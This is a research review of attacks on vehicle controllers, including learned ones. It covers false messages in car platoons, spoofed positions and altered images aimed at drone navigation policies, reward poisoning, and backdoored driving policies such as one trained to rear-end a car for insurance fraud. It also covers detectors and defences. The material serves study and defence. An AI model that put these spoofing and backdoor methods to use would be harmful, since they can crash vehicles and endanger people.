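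The learned weights left a smaller lasting error than fixed weights from a Kalman filter given the noise level of each source. But the filter did not account for an attacker, so it was a weak baseline. Averaging the middle two of the four readings would limit the effect of one false source from the first reading onward, without any training, but the experiment did not include this rule. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest feeding the gap error back into the acceleration formula, which would correct much of the steady drift whatever the weights. Their results are good evidence for changing the weights during an attack, but they don't show that this requires RL.

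### Learning to tune or correct a conventional controller

*A Reinforcement Learning-Based Parameter Tuning Approach* (Javidi-Niroumand and Sargolzaei, 2025) uses RL to tune parameters before the car drives. In the simulated platoon, the leader sends its control command to the follower, and an attacker adds a false signal to it. The follower's controller includes a small neural network that estimates the false signal so that the controller can subtract it.

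They prove that the follower's error stays within a bound if the controller's gains satisfy certain inequalities. The proof also requires the false signal to be limited in size and to change smoothly, so it does not cover a sudden jump. Many sets of gains satisfy the inequalities, and RL searches for a good one. The reward is

−(gap error)² − (error in the estimate of the false signal)²

Training took 25 simulated drives and produced a list of fixed gains, so no RL policy acts while the car is driving. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) gap error in four attack scenarios.

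| Controller | Gap error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CACC | 3.8 to 4.5 m, with crashes |
| Secure controller, gains set by hand | 0.28 to 0.29 m |
| Secure controller, gains from an earlier optimisation | 0.14 to 0.41 m |
| Secure controller, gains from RL | 0.06 to 0.08 m |

Most of the protection came from the secure controller itself, which removed more than 90% of the ordinary controller's error in following distance with hand-set gains. RL tuning removed about three quarters of the remaining error, which is the 76% improvement that Javidi-Niroumand and Sargolzaei emphasise. The estimate of the false signal improved by about 50% in the first two scenarios and by about 40% in the two harder ones.

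Vyas and Dey use learning more directly. In their platoon of battery-electric cars, the attacker falsifies both the acceleration message from the car ahead and the follower's battery current sensor. The false current reading makes the battery deliver the wrong power, so the car does not accelerate as its controller commanded. A learned policy then adds a correction of up to 10 metres per second squared in either direction.

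The policy receives the gap error and the residual of the car's measured motion. During training, it earned 10 points at each step with a gap error of at most one metre and lost 1,000 points otherwise. In a simulated drive with both falsifications, the follower's gap fell below the 5-metre minimum without the policy but stayed close to its normal value with it.

The protection failed when the false acceleration exceeded 15 metres per second squared, because the correction had reached its limit. This matters little in practice, because ordinary cars cannot accelerate or brake that hard and a simple plausibility check would reject the message.

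A more serious weakness is that the system needs the true speed and acceleration of the car ahead to calculate the residual, and it takes these from a model of that car instead of from the messages. The model can match the leader's planned drive in a simulation, but on a road the follower cannot know in advance when the car ahead will brake. The study also simulated only one follower.

### Checking messages against on-board sensors

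Another way to protect a platoon is to compare the messages with what the follower's own sensors measure. Kalogiannis and colleagues tested a detector of this kind based on a Kalman filter. It detected attacks in steady driving, but it also raised an alarm whenever a car joined or left the platoon, even when all the data were true. They replaced it with statistical models trained separately on steady driving, joining and leaving. These reached an F1 score of about 87%. (The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number, and 100% is perfect.)

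Detection can also come too late. The Kalman filter needed 1.5 to 3.9 seconds to detect an attack, whereas the earlier example of hidden braking ended in a crash after about 2.4 seconds. In one simulation, switching from CACC to ACC after the alarm prevented a collision, but not when a second attacker also jammed the radio messages.

Boddupalli and colleagues built a detector called RACCON, which lets the conventional CACC formula control the vehicle during normal driving. A neural network learns from attack-free driving data to predict the acceleration the formula normally commands. If the actual command differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, RACCON treats the message as false. This training requires no recordings of real attacks, and such recordings hardly exist.

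After an alarm, RACCON discards the reported acceleration and estimates it from successive measurements of the speed of the car ahead. The formula calculates a new acceleration command from this estimate, and a second neural network proposes an alternative. A hand-written check then selects a command that would keep a safe headway even if the car ahead stopped suddenly. If neither command passes, the car falls back to ACC and increases its headway from 0.55 to 1.2 seconds.

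Accuracy on honest data was a poor guide to security. A network that used recent history predicted honest driving best, but the team chose a simpler one whose errors were three to nine times as large. Under four simulated attacks, the simpler network never let the headway fall below 0.55 seconds. With the more accurate network, the headway was too short 63% of the time in one attack, the same as with no protection. According to the team, the CACC formula has no memory, so the more accurate network had learned patterns over time that were not really there.

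False alarms were common. In the test used to choose the threshold, the attacker falsified about 25% of the messages. At thresholds that caught nearly all of them, only 25% to 35% of RACCON's alarms were correct, little better than the 25% it would have achieved by flagging every message. Because of the hand-written check, a false alarm should reduce efficiency rather than safety, but frequent alarms would remove much of the benefit of CACC.

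Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2024), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, designed a controller whose safety does not depend on detecting the attack. It needs no learning. One part of the acceleration command comes from on-board sensors, as in ACC, and the other part comes from the radio messages. A safety filter limits the second part and removes it completely when

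gap ≤ closing speed × (maximum speed / maximum braking)

The sensor-based part then brakes as hard as it can. For a maximum speed of 100 km/h and maximum braking of 0.8 g, the filter acts when the time to collision falls to about 3.5 seconds.

This leaves enough room even if the car ahead makes an emergency stop. If both cars brake equally hard, the closing speed *u* stays constant until the front car stops, and the follower then needs a little further to stop as well. The total loss of gap is

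*u* × (*v* − *u*/2) / *b*

where *v* is the follower's speed and *b* is the maximum braking. This is always less than *u* times the maximum speed divided by *b*, which is the gap at which the filter acts. For a follower travelling at 25 metres per second and closing at 2, the filter acts at 7.1 metres and the emergency stop uses 6.1 of them.

The result holds even if the attacker knows the whole controller and nobody detects the false messages. The method also allows gaps of only 5 to 10 metres. A separate detector limits the loss of performance by switching a follower to ACC when the messages look false. The platoon can then move the compromised vehicle to the back, where no other car uses its messages. Lyons and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on four small robot cars.

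The proof assumes that all the cars can brake equally hard and that their brakes respond immediately. Neither is true of real cars, so a real platoon would need a larger margin. The proof still gives a stronger guarantee against false messages than any of the learned defences.

It also assumes that the on-board sensors are correct. Lyons and colleagues argue that falsifying a car's lidar requires a device close to the car, which makes such attacks difficult in practice. Boddupalli and colleagues acknowledge research in which attackers compromised vehicle sensors, but treat such attacks as a separate problem. A radar that overstated the gap would also mislead the safety filter. Ferdowsi and colleagues falsified camera and radar readings, but only of speed.

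### The missing test of a learned platoon controller

None of these experiments falsified the measurements of a learned platoon controller while it was driving. The closest are those of Ferdowsi and colleagues, who used learned sensor weights but a fixed formula for the acceleration, and Vyas and Dey, whose correction policy received a correct gap measurement throughout. Other researchers have studied different attacks, planting hidden triggers in a learned traffic controller during training or testing learned followers against hostile lead vehicles.

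Huang and Zhu stated in 2019 that manipulated data can make platoon vehicles collide. This is well supported in simulation for conventional controllers but has not been tested for learned ones.

A learned follower is unlikely to be immune to false data. In Jiang and colleagues' controller, a false gap would affect both the conventional formula and the learned correction. A policy that uses the leader's reported acceleration could be misled by a false value, as PATH is. Training might make the policy less sensitive to such an input or much more sensitive, and the existing platoon experiments do not show which.

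## Drones fed false positions and images

Researchers have attacked learned controllers more directly in drones than in platoons. In three sets of simulations, they fed false positions or altered images to a trained navigation policy during flight, and the drone crashed. Tests on real drones have so far targeted other kinds of software.

### How a policy combines its camera and its destination

A typical learned navigation policy finds obstacles with a depth image, in which each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface. Convolution layers slide small filters across the image to pick out features such as edges and condense it into a short list of numbers. The network joins this list with the distance and direction to the destination, which come from the drone's estimated position. Further layers convert the combined list into a speed and a turn.

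Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a policy of this kind in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*. A pretrained image encoder reduces 20,736 pixels to 128 numbers. Only seven other numbers describe the way to the goal and the drone's rotation, and they pass through two small separate layers before being combined with the encoder's output.

Jung, Hong and Yoon, in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, argue that this design lets a false position override the camera's depth image. The same layers steer the drone towards its destination and away from obstacles, so a change in the apparent destination can change the action even when an obstacle is very close. If a wall is 6 metres ahead, the drone should fly straight and stop before the wall when its destination is 4 metres ahead, but turn when its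 destination is 10 metres ahead. The depth image is the same in both cases, so an attacker who makes a destination behind the wall appear to be in front of it can keep the drone from turning.

They also argue that the position has a large influence because it enters the network late, after the convolution layers have condensed the image. This argument is less convincing, since training determines how strongly each input affects the output, wherever it enters.

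*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) estimates how much each input contributed to the turns of a similar policy. While the drone passed an obstacle, the direction to the goal pushed it back towards its original course and the depth image pushed it away from the obstacle. In normal flight, the depth image outweighed the goal direction when the drone had to avoid an obstacle. The distance to the goal had little effect on turning.

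### Simulated flights with false positions

Jung and colleagues trained a policy to fly a drone in AirSim, a realistic flight simulator. They first let the attacker feed the policy any position, as though the autopilot made no checks. The attacker searched for positions that would make the policy steer the drone toward an obstacle. The drone reached its destination when not attacked, but collided when attacked.

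This attacker had to know the policy's parameters and the drone's position and current depth image. Jung and colleagues assume that an attacker could work out the image from the drone's position and orientation, which would take a detailed model of the surroundings. They accept that the attack would be difficult in practice.

Their more realistic attack could use only false positions that the PX4 autopilot would accept. In a different simulator, they fed PX4 false satellite positions and measured how far its position estimate could shift without PX4 rejecting the false data. They then returned to AirSim and kept the false position given to the policy within that limit. The drone hit an obstacle between it and its destination, and also hit the obstacle when the destination lay off to one side.

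Jung and colleagues say this second attacker needs to know only the drone's true position, which could come from radar or by sight. But their method also uses the positions of the obstacle and the destination, so the attacker would have to know or guess where the drone was going.

The depth image was genuine in these flights, so they are evidence that an attack on the drone's position data can succeed even when the image is correct. The evidence is limited because the paper shows example flights but gives no failure rates, so we can't tell how often the attack would work. The paper also doesn't compare the joined design with one that handles obstacles separately.

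PX4 and the policy also never ran together as one system. In a real drone, the policy's response to a false position changes the drone's motion, which affects how the estimator evaluates the next satellite reading. The combined effect could be stronger or weaker than the separate tests suggest.

Panda ran an estimator, a learned policy and a flight controller together in simulation, using a purpose-built Kalman filter in place of PX4. Without an attack, the drone completed about 98% of its missions. Under three simple kinds of false position, it completed 45–67%. Panda then used repeated simulated flights to search for falsifications that did more damage but were still hard to detect. These cut mission success to 28–29% and raised the median collision rate from 2% to 70–72%.

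Four detectors that used the estimator's residuals scored 0.50 to 0.56 against the optimised attacks. This score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked stretch of flight as more suspicious than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors that monitored the drone's estimated movements did only a little better, raising an alarm in roughly 10–20% of attacked flights.

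Panda's drone had no camera, and a false position made it misjudge the locations of both the obstacles and the destination. A conventional controller with the same inputs might have crashed just as often, but Panda did not test one. The experiment shows how dangerous accepting a false position can be, but not whether a false position would override camera images.

### Small changes to the depth image

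Hickling and colleagues falsified the drone's image but not its position. In their simulation, a policy steered the drone through a 20-metre obstacle course by setting its forward speed and rate of turn. They also tested the policy with a hand-written artificial potential field, which could push the drone away from nearby obstacles. The drone completed the course in 80% of runs without the field and in 97% with it.

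The attacker had full access to the policy and used its gradients to find small pixel changes that would alter the drone's turn. At the strength used in the main tests, the changes were almost invisible. The drone recovered from a single altered image, so the attack lasted for five steps in a row, starting at a random moment. Under this attack, the drone completed the course only 35% of the time.

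The paper's summary presents this as a fall from 97% to 35%, but the drone achieved 97% with the potential field on, and the team switched the field off during the attack. A fairer baseline is the 80% that the drone achieved without the field. The paper's conclusion appears to use this baseline, because it gives a reduction of 56%, which is the relative drop from 80% to 35%. The experiment does not show whether the potential field would have prevented some of the crashes. The field's designers knew where the simulated obstacles were, but a real drone in an unfamiliar place would have to find obstacles with its own sensors, which an attacker might also deceive.

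The effect depended on the drone's distance from the obstacle. At 3 metres, the false image changed the commanded turn by about 25 degrees per second, and at 2 metres by about 53. The drone could turn at no more than 45 degrees per second in either direction, so a change of 53 must have reversed the direction of the turn. At 1 metre, where the obstacle filled the whole image, the attack had no effect. Hickling and colleagues suggest that the attack had no edges left to use.

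The joined design sometimes protected the drone from false images. When the destination lay far to one side, the direction input steered the drone strongly towards it, so it was harder for a false image to turn the drone further away. Jung and colleagues identify the same feature as a weakness against false positions.

### Detecting an attack from the policy's explanations

Hickling and colleagues also built two detectors for altered images. An altered image may look normal, but the alteration changes which parts of the image influence the policy's decision, and the detectors check for that change. They measure influence with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its players. Here the method divides the commanded turn among the policy's inputs.

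If a policy had only two inputs, an image and a bearing (the direction to the goal), the image's share would be

½ × [*f*(image) − *f*(neither)] + ½ × [*f*(both) − *f*(bearing)]

where *f* is the turn the policy commands when it has only the inputs in brackets. Suppose it commands no turn with neither input, 20 degrees per second to the right with the image alone, 10 to the left with the bearing alone, and 16 to the right with both. The image's share is ½ × 20 + ½ × 26 = 23 to the right, and the same calculation gives the bearing 7 to the left. The shares add up to the actual turn of 16. An exact calculation would take far too long for a whole image, so the team used an approximation called DeepSHAP.

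One detector calculates a value for every pixel in five successive depth images and passes the resulting images through a convolutional network. The other uses 48 values from a layer inside the policy, shortly before the image and position inputs are combined. It processes these values over ten steps with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is suited to sequences.

| Detector | Values examined | Accuracy | Time per check |
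|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | One per pixel, over five images | 80% | 13 to 21 seconds |
| LSTM | 48 per step, over ten steps | 91% | 0.02 seconds |

Guessing would be right half the time, because the tests used equal numbers of normal and attacked observations. The policy needs about 0.05 seconds to choose an action, so the LSTM detector can keep up with it. The convolutional detector is too slow because each check takes 13 seconds, in which the drone would fly the length of the course at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second.

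Some of the missed attacks probably did little harm. Only about six in ten altered images changed the drone's turn rate by 30 degrees per second or more, and Hickling and colleagues suspect that the rest barely changed the explanation either.

False alarms may be the bigger problem. The paper reports overall accuracy without separating false alarms from missed attacks. If the LSTM detector's errors were evenly divided between the two, it would raise a false alarm on about one normal step in eleven. The team's procedure stops the drone at the first alarm, so most flights of 30 steps or more would end early even without an attack. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help, but it would also give a real attack more time to work.

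The system can only respond by stopping, because it cannot recover the correct action. The attacks were not designed to fool the detector, and the team did not test the detector on false positions.

### Which sensor is easiest to falsify

Jung and colleagues consider positions a more practical target than images, because an attack on a depth image has to change many pixels precisely. This is true of calculated changes like those in the obstacle-course experiment, which on a real drone would probably require access to its computer or to the link from its sensor. But cruder methods can also deceive cameras.

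Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, used projected light to create false obstacles. Their targets were stereo cameras, which find depth by comparing the views from two lenses:

depth = focal length × distance between the lenses / disparity

The disparity is how far an object shifts between the left and right images. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 10 centimetres apart, a disparity of 10 pixels means a depth of 7 metres, and 140 pixels means half a metre. Bright light can make the software match two spots that do not belong to the same object and calculate a depth for something that isn't there.

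The attacker needed no access to the drone's hardware, software or images, but the light had to reach the lenses. The attack worked from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. It made a flying DJI drone stop suddenly or drift away.

That drone's obstacle avoidance was conventional and overrode the pilot's commands. A navigation system that gave obstacle avoidance the same priority would resist the attack that Jung and colleagues describe, because a false destination could not make it ignore a visible wall. But false depth data would then be more powerful, since it could override everything else.

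An attacker can send a counterfeit satellite signal by radio without access to the drone or a view of its camera lens, and the methods are well researched. The attacker still has to track the drone and get past the estimator's checks. A drone can also navigate without satellites. Dutta and colleagues used visual-inertial odometry, which estimates movement from camera images and inertial readings. This removes the satellite signal as a target but makes the drone depend more on its camera. Other researchers have used printed patterns to distort the distance that a visual odometry system reports.

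Inertial sensors seem the hardest to falsify in flight. Ultrasound can disturb them, but Zhou and colleagues note that earlier ultrasound attacks worked only from about 10 centimetres and disabled the drone instead of steering it. Satellite positions look like the most practical of the three to falsify from a distance, at least against a drone that depends on them.

### Tests on real drones

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person. A trained neural network draws a box around the person in each camera image, and a conventional rule, rather than an RL policy, moves the drone forward when the box shrinks, because people look smaller when they are further away. A printed pattern on an umbrella made the network draw the box too small, so the drone flew closer. The team designed the patterns using tracking networks they could inspect, but the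 attack also affected three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect. In some demonstrations, the drone was captured or crashed.

*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) describes laboratory flights in which one drone carried printed images to mislead another. The victim drone used a network trained on labelled pictures to estimate a person's position and followed that estimate. The attacker knew the network in full and tried to lead the victim along a chosen path.

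The images clearly distracted the drone, but the attacker had only loose control of it, so "kidnapping" is a strong word for the result. The drone was on average 0.34 metres from the attacker's path when both the person and the attacker were present, compared with 0.57 metres with no attacker. The whole path was only a metre wide. Hanfeld and colleagues add that the person's own movements helped to lower the error in the combined test.

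In the bachelor's project *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks*, Belkadi (2024) used RL to train a flight controller, an attacker and a countermeasure, and ran experiments on real drones. The attacker altered the control signals that the controller sent out, but the controller's measurements were correct, so the project does not show how a learned policy responds to false measurements.

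No published flight test appears to have combined a real drone, a navigation policy trained with RL and falsified sensor data, although the equipment for one exists. The policy that Dutta and colleagues trained in simulation flew 650 metres outdoors among obstacles, on a drone more than ten times as heavy as the simulated one. It coped with wind and ordinary sensor noise, and its training had included small random errors in position. The walking-robot experiments showed that random errors are a much milder test than deliberate ones, so these flights provide little evidence of how the policy would behave under attack.

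## False data during training and hidden triggers

False data during training can permanently change the policy, so the vehicle may act wrongly even when all its sensors are correct. If an attacker falsifies measurements only after training, the policy doesn't change, and the vehicle can behave normally again once the false data stop.

### How a false position corrupts the reward

Suppose the reward in Huang and Zhu's drone example is the negative of the satellite-measured distance to a landing pad, and spoofing shifts every measured position 20 metres to the east. The drone then earns the highest reward 20 metres west of the pad, where the measured distance is zero.

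The lasting effect depends on how the policy locates the pad. If it uses a camera, it learns to stop 20 metres west of the pad in the image and keeps doing so after the spoofing ends. If it steers by the same satellite positions, the observations and the reward contain the same error. The policy then learns to bring the measured distance to zero, which is the right rule once the positions are correct again. In this simple case, spoofing does lasting harm only when the reward and the observations come from different sensors.

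Spoofing can corrupt a reward in this way only if the policy trains on a real vehicle. Most of the driving and flying policies described so far trained in simulators, which calculate the reward from exact positions. To corrupt those policies, an attacker would have to tamper with the training software, its data or the finished network.

### A limit on the damage

Huang and Zhu analysed false rewards for Q-learning, a classic RL algorithm. They use costs, which the controller minimises, instead of rewards. Q-learning keeps a table with one value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each action *a* in each state *s*. This value estimates the total discounted cost of taking that action and then making the best choices afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the value part of the way towards a new estimate:

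new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [cost + γ × (lowest *Q* in the next state) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and α is a step size that shrinks during training. The trained policy chooses the action with the lowest value in each state.

The attacker changes only the cost. Huang and Zhu call the attack "stealthy" if the same action in the same state always produces the same false cost. The word usually means that the system's checks do not reject the falsified data. They prove that Q-learning still converges to a single set of values if the false costs are consistent in this sense and limited in size. An engineer who checked only whether the values had settled would therefore not detect the attack.

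They also prove a limit on how far the values can move. Let *F* be the largest change to any cost and *V* the largest resulting change to any value in the table. Each value is a cost plus γ times an average of later values, so it can change by at most *F* + γ*V*. Therefore *V* ≤ *F* + γ*V*, which gives

*V* ≤ *F* / (1 − γ)

Changing the costs by at most 1 can move the values by at most 5 when γ = 0.8 and by at most 100 when γ = 0.99.

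Changing the values changes the policy only if a different action then has the lowest cost in some state. Suppose every table that gives the attacker's preferred policy has at least one entry that differs from its true value by *M* or more. Then a falsification smaller than (1 − γ) × *M* cannot produce that policy. If two actions have almost the same value, *M* can be very small and the limit gives little protection.

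### The reservoir example

Huang and Zhu illustrate the limit with a simplified hydroelectric dam. The reservoir has three water levels, and the controller can open or shut a valve that feeds the turbine. Generating electricity counts as a negative cost, and shutting the valve when the water is high has a cost of 30 because the reservoir could overflow. With a discount factor of 0.8, Q-learning arrives at these values:

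| Water level | Valve shut | Valve open |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8.71 | −26.61 |
| Medium | −15.48 | −27.19 |
| Low | −19.12 | −15.30 |

The best policy opens the valve at the high and medium levels and shuts it at the low level. The attacker wants the controller to shut it at the high level too, so that the reservoir overflows. At the high level, the values of opening and shutting the valve differ by 35.32. The smallest change that makes them equal moves each value 17.66 toward the other. The attacker must therefore change at least one cost by at least (1 − 0.8) × 17.66 = 3.532.

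This limit is cautious. The most effective falsification of size *x* raises the long-run cost of opening the valve by 5*x* and that of shutting it by 3*x*, so the difference shrinks by only 2*x*. To overcome a difference of 35.32, *x* has to exceed 17.66, five times the guaranteed limit of 3.532.

An attacker who can change the costs without limit can make the controller learn any policy. The attacker may not have to falsify the cost in the state where they want the action to change. In the dam example, falsifying the cost at the medium level can make the controller open the valve at the low level, which drains water that the reservoir needs to store. To plan such an attack, the attacker needs to know how the water level responds to the valve.

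The proofs cover a finite table of states and actions, and the dam's table has only six entries. A car's speed and gap vary continuously, and a deep network generalises from one situation to others, so a false reward in one situation can change the controller's actions in many others. The proofs also assume that the controller observes the true state.

### A car controller with a hidden trigger

An attacker who can alter the training may prefer a policy that works well until a particular situation occurs. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the situation that activates it a trigger. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) built backdoors into a learned car controller.

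They simulated 21 vehicles on a single-lane ring road 230 metres long. When people drive all the vehicles, stop-and-go waves form. They trained one automated car to remove the waves by controlling its own acceleration. The policy observed the speeds and positions of its own car and the car in front, and smoothed the traffic within about 50 seconds.

The attacker in this study has access to the finished policy and to examples of its normal driving. They add examples that pair the trigger with a harmful acceleration, retrain the policy on the combined data and supply the retrained policy to the victim. A company that installs a controller trained by someone else could be exposed to this attack.

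The trigger is a combination of speeds and distance that can occur in real traffic, and the driver in front can create it deliberately. The car's sensor readings are accurate at that moment, so a residual test has no false reading to detect. Wang and colleagues also chose triggers that resembled ordinary driving. They measured how unusual each one was with a weighted distance like the one in the residual test. About 99% of the ordinary data lay within 27 units of the average, and the two single-lane triggers were 15.5 and 8.8 units from it.

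One backdoor caused congestion by making the car brake and then accelerate unnecessarily. The stop-and-go waves returned, and some vehicles eventually came to a complete halt. Such waves travel away from the car that started them, which makes the cause hard to find.

The other backdoor was designed for insurance fraud. When the driver in front slowed down in the way that triggered it, the automated car accelerated and hit the front vehicle from behind. In many countries the rear driver is considered at fault, so the driver in front could claim compensation. The original policy braked in the same situation and avoided the collision.

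The insurance attack caused a crash in all 20 simulated runs, each with a different starting arrangement of traffic. Without the trigger, the policy with the backdoor drove almost as well as the original, with an average total reward of 468.2 compared with 469.2. The largest loss of reward in any experiment was 1%. An ordinary driving test would therefore be unlikely to expose the backdoor unless it included the trigger.

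The attack also worked on a two-lane ring, where the crash blocked one lane and caused waves in the other. To check whether the original network was vulnerable because it had fitted its training data too closely, the team trained another version with a penalty on large weights, which discourages this. The backdoor still caused a crash in the new version.

Wang and colleagues then tried two published detection methods, which examine the values inside the network as it processes each example. The spectral signatures method flags examples that are statistical outliers. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups and checks whether the triggers form a group of their own. Neither method could separate the triggers from normal driving, even though the researchers gave both methods the trigger examples, which a buyer of the finished controller might not have. The clustering method's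 score for how clearly the data split into two groups was 0.75 with the triggers and 0.74 without them.

The crash would probably be minor, because traffic on the ring moves at only about 14 km/h. A hand-written failsafe like the one on Lichtlé and colleagues' car might well have prevented it, since the speed and gap readings were correct and showed the danger. Such a failsafe would do less against the congestion attack, because it overrides the policy to make the car brake and would not prevent unnecessary braking. Wang and colleagues did not test such a failsafe.

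A later paper, *Optimal Smoothing Distribution Exploration for Backdoor Neutralization in Deep Learning-based Traffic Systems* (2023), defends against the same insurance attack with smoothing, which adds random noise to the controller's inputs so that a narrow trigger loses its effect. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the trigger but weak enough for the car to keep driving well.

### A trigger on a real robot

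Most research on backdoors in RL has used simulations, where the attacker can often control everything the policy observes. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on a small wheeled robot that drove to a goal indoors while avoiding obstacles. Its policy combined camera images with distance readings from a laser scanner. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which changed the image but not the laser readings.

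Three older attacks worked in 21% to 57% of trials. The laser readings varied from one drive to the next, so the policy never received quite the same combination of inputs, even when the patch looked the same. A new attack designed to handle this variation succeeded in 83.5% of trials. Depending on the version, it made the robot turn, stop or drive straight at an obstacle. Without the patch, the backdoored policy reached the goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a policy with no backdoor.

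The team repeated the test with a second training algorithm, and the new attack succeeded in 76.3% of trials. These results show that a backdoor planted in simulation can work on a physical machine with two kinds of sensor. The extra sensor made the older attacks less reliable, but it was not a dependable defence. The tests used a slow indoor robot, so the results may not carry over to a car in traffic or a drone in flight.

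### Detecting a trigger while the policy runs

Many earlier defences try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy to ignore it. Retraining takes time, and a buyer may not have access to the network's parameters. Several methods from 2026 instead monitor the policy's actions or search for triggers from outside the network.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the probability of each action with its usual value. At each step they calculate

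drift = ½ × the sum over all actions of [(*p* − μ) / σ]²

where *p* is the probability the policy now gives to an action, and μ and σ are that probability's mean and standard deviation in clean runs. If braking normally has a probability of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a sudden rise to 0.30 adds 8 to the drift. After five steps in a row with unusually high drift, the system starts to replace some of the policy's actions with reference actions from clean runs.

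In the video game Breakout, a hidden trigger cut the average score from 445 to 33, and the defence BehaviorGuard raised it to 518. BehaviorGuard also did well against attacks that keep the rewards looking normal during training. These attacks weakened two older defences that rely on unusual rewards.

This correction method would be hard to use on a road. In the single-player games, the reference is the most common action at the same point in clean runs. That can work when every game starts in much the same way, but the right action for a car 40 seconds into a journey depends on the traffic around it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the system may need recalibration when conditions change. They also leave to future work the problem of attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

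*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) judges each action together with the situation in which the policy takes it. It uses 20,000 recorded normal runs to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. The uncertainty is high for combinations of situation and action unlike the recorded ones. The model requires a complete run. To judge the current step while a run is still in progress, the detector joins the events so far to the endings of recorded runs and averages the resulting uncertainties, leaving out the extremes.

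This approach could suit the insurance attack, where the speeds and gap look ordinary but accelerating in that situation does not. However, Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard only on games, where it scored about 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also tested hard-coded backdoors, in which the attacker leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a harmful second policy with a rule for switching to it. Several older detectors fell to about 0.5 on these, while PolicyGuard scored about 0.87. One older method, SHINE, still scored above 0.8, but it needs the complete run, and by then a car could already have crashed.

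False alarms would be a serious problem in a vehicle. Against one recent attack, PolicyGuard detected 75% to 80% of the triggered steps but also flagged about 10% of the normal ones. At that rate, it would raise a false alarm about once a second for a controller that acts ten times a second. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay detection, and in the insurance attack the crash came only about one second after the trigger.

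Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector and tried to make their harmful actions look normal. In two games, these attackers could not keep the backdoor effective, normal play good and uncertainty low at the same time. This is encouraging, but a car controller may be easier to attack this way, because a small change in acceleration can be harmful when the gap is short.

### Searching for triggers before deployment

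A buyer can also look for triggers in a simulator before using the policy. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries many sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further. The search chooses an opponent's actions to make the policy perform as badly as possible. It needs only the policy's responses, not its internal parameters.

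In a contest between simulated humanoid runners, the search found triggers in more than 99% of attempts. When the system later detected an opponent's action close to a known trigger, it replaced the policy's action with one it planned. This raised the policy's win rate from 35% to 53%.

The same idea could apply to the backdoor in *Stop-and-Go*, whose trigger depends on how the car in front drives. A search could vary that car's driving and record which patterns cause a crash. It would also find weaknesses that nobody planted, which would be just as useful to fix. But Chen and colleagues did not test vehicles, and they acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers. They also cite attacks that insert a backdoor after training by altering the finished network, so a clean result applies only to the version the buyer tested.

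## Whether false data can turn a vehicle into a weapon

An attacker who falsifies a vehicle's data may have one of four goals, from easiest to hardest: to make it stop, crash anywhere, leave its route, or hit a chosen person or place. To stop or crash the vehicle, the attacker may only have to make its measurements useless. To divert it, they have to mislead it while keeping it moving. To hit a chosen target, they also have to control where it ends up.

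Suppose a drone navigates by satellite alone and spoofing makes it arrive 100 metres west of its destination. To make it reach a particular spot, an attacker must know its destination, and if they are wrong about that by 50 metres, the drone will miss by 50 metres. If the target is a person who is walking, the attacker has to keep changing the false data, and the autopilot's checks limit how quickly it can change. A drone with a working camera may also steer around the person.

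### False data and stolen command

Huang and Zhu warned of drones "commanded to collide" with a crowd or a building, but this threat comes from stolen command, not false data. An attacker who has taken over the command link can enter a new destination, and the drone flies there with all its sensors working correctly. Whether the controller was trained with RL or written by hand makes little difference, because either kind flies the drone to the destination it is given. The main protection is to verify who sent the command.

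When an attacker falsifies only measurements, the operator keeps command and the controller keeps its original goal, so the attacker can influence the vehicle only through the controller's mistakes. This can be much weaker than altering the vehicle's controls directly. In He and Mori's racing simulator, changing the steering directly often made the car crash, while false measurements almost never did.

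An attacker might push a drone off course even without falsifying its sensor data, because a drone with collision avoidance will turn away from another aircraft that flies at it.

### Stopping and crashing

Stopping a drone is comparatively easy because its own safety system may do it. In *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a drone's inertial sensor stops supplying fresh readings. The attacker changes the sensor's settings rather than forging a position or speed, so the autopilot receives old, meaningless or missing data.

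The team simulated a drone flying a straight route at a height of 50 metres under ArduPilot. Each fault lasted one second, and they repeated it in 11 flights.

| What the autopilot received | What happened in 11 flights |
|---|---|
| The last reading, repeated | The failsafe landed the drone every time |
| A constant false value | The failsafe reacted every time, but the drone still crashed |
| Random values | 8 crashes, 5 of them without a failsafe reaction; 3 flights completed |
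| No readings | The drone crashed every time, and the failsafe never reacted |

ArduPilot's failsafe waits for at least a second of abnormal residuals before it acts. When the false reading was constant, the failsafe reacted after 1.2 seconds on average, but by then the drone could not recover. When the readings stopped altogether, the failsafe did not react, probably because the estimator whose residuals it monitors had stalled as well.

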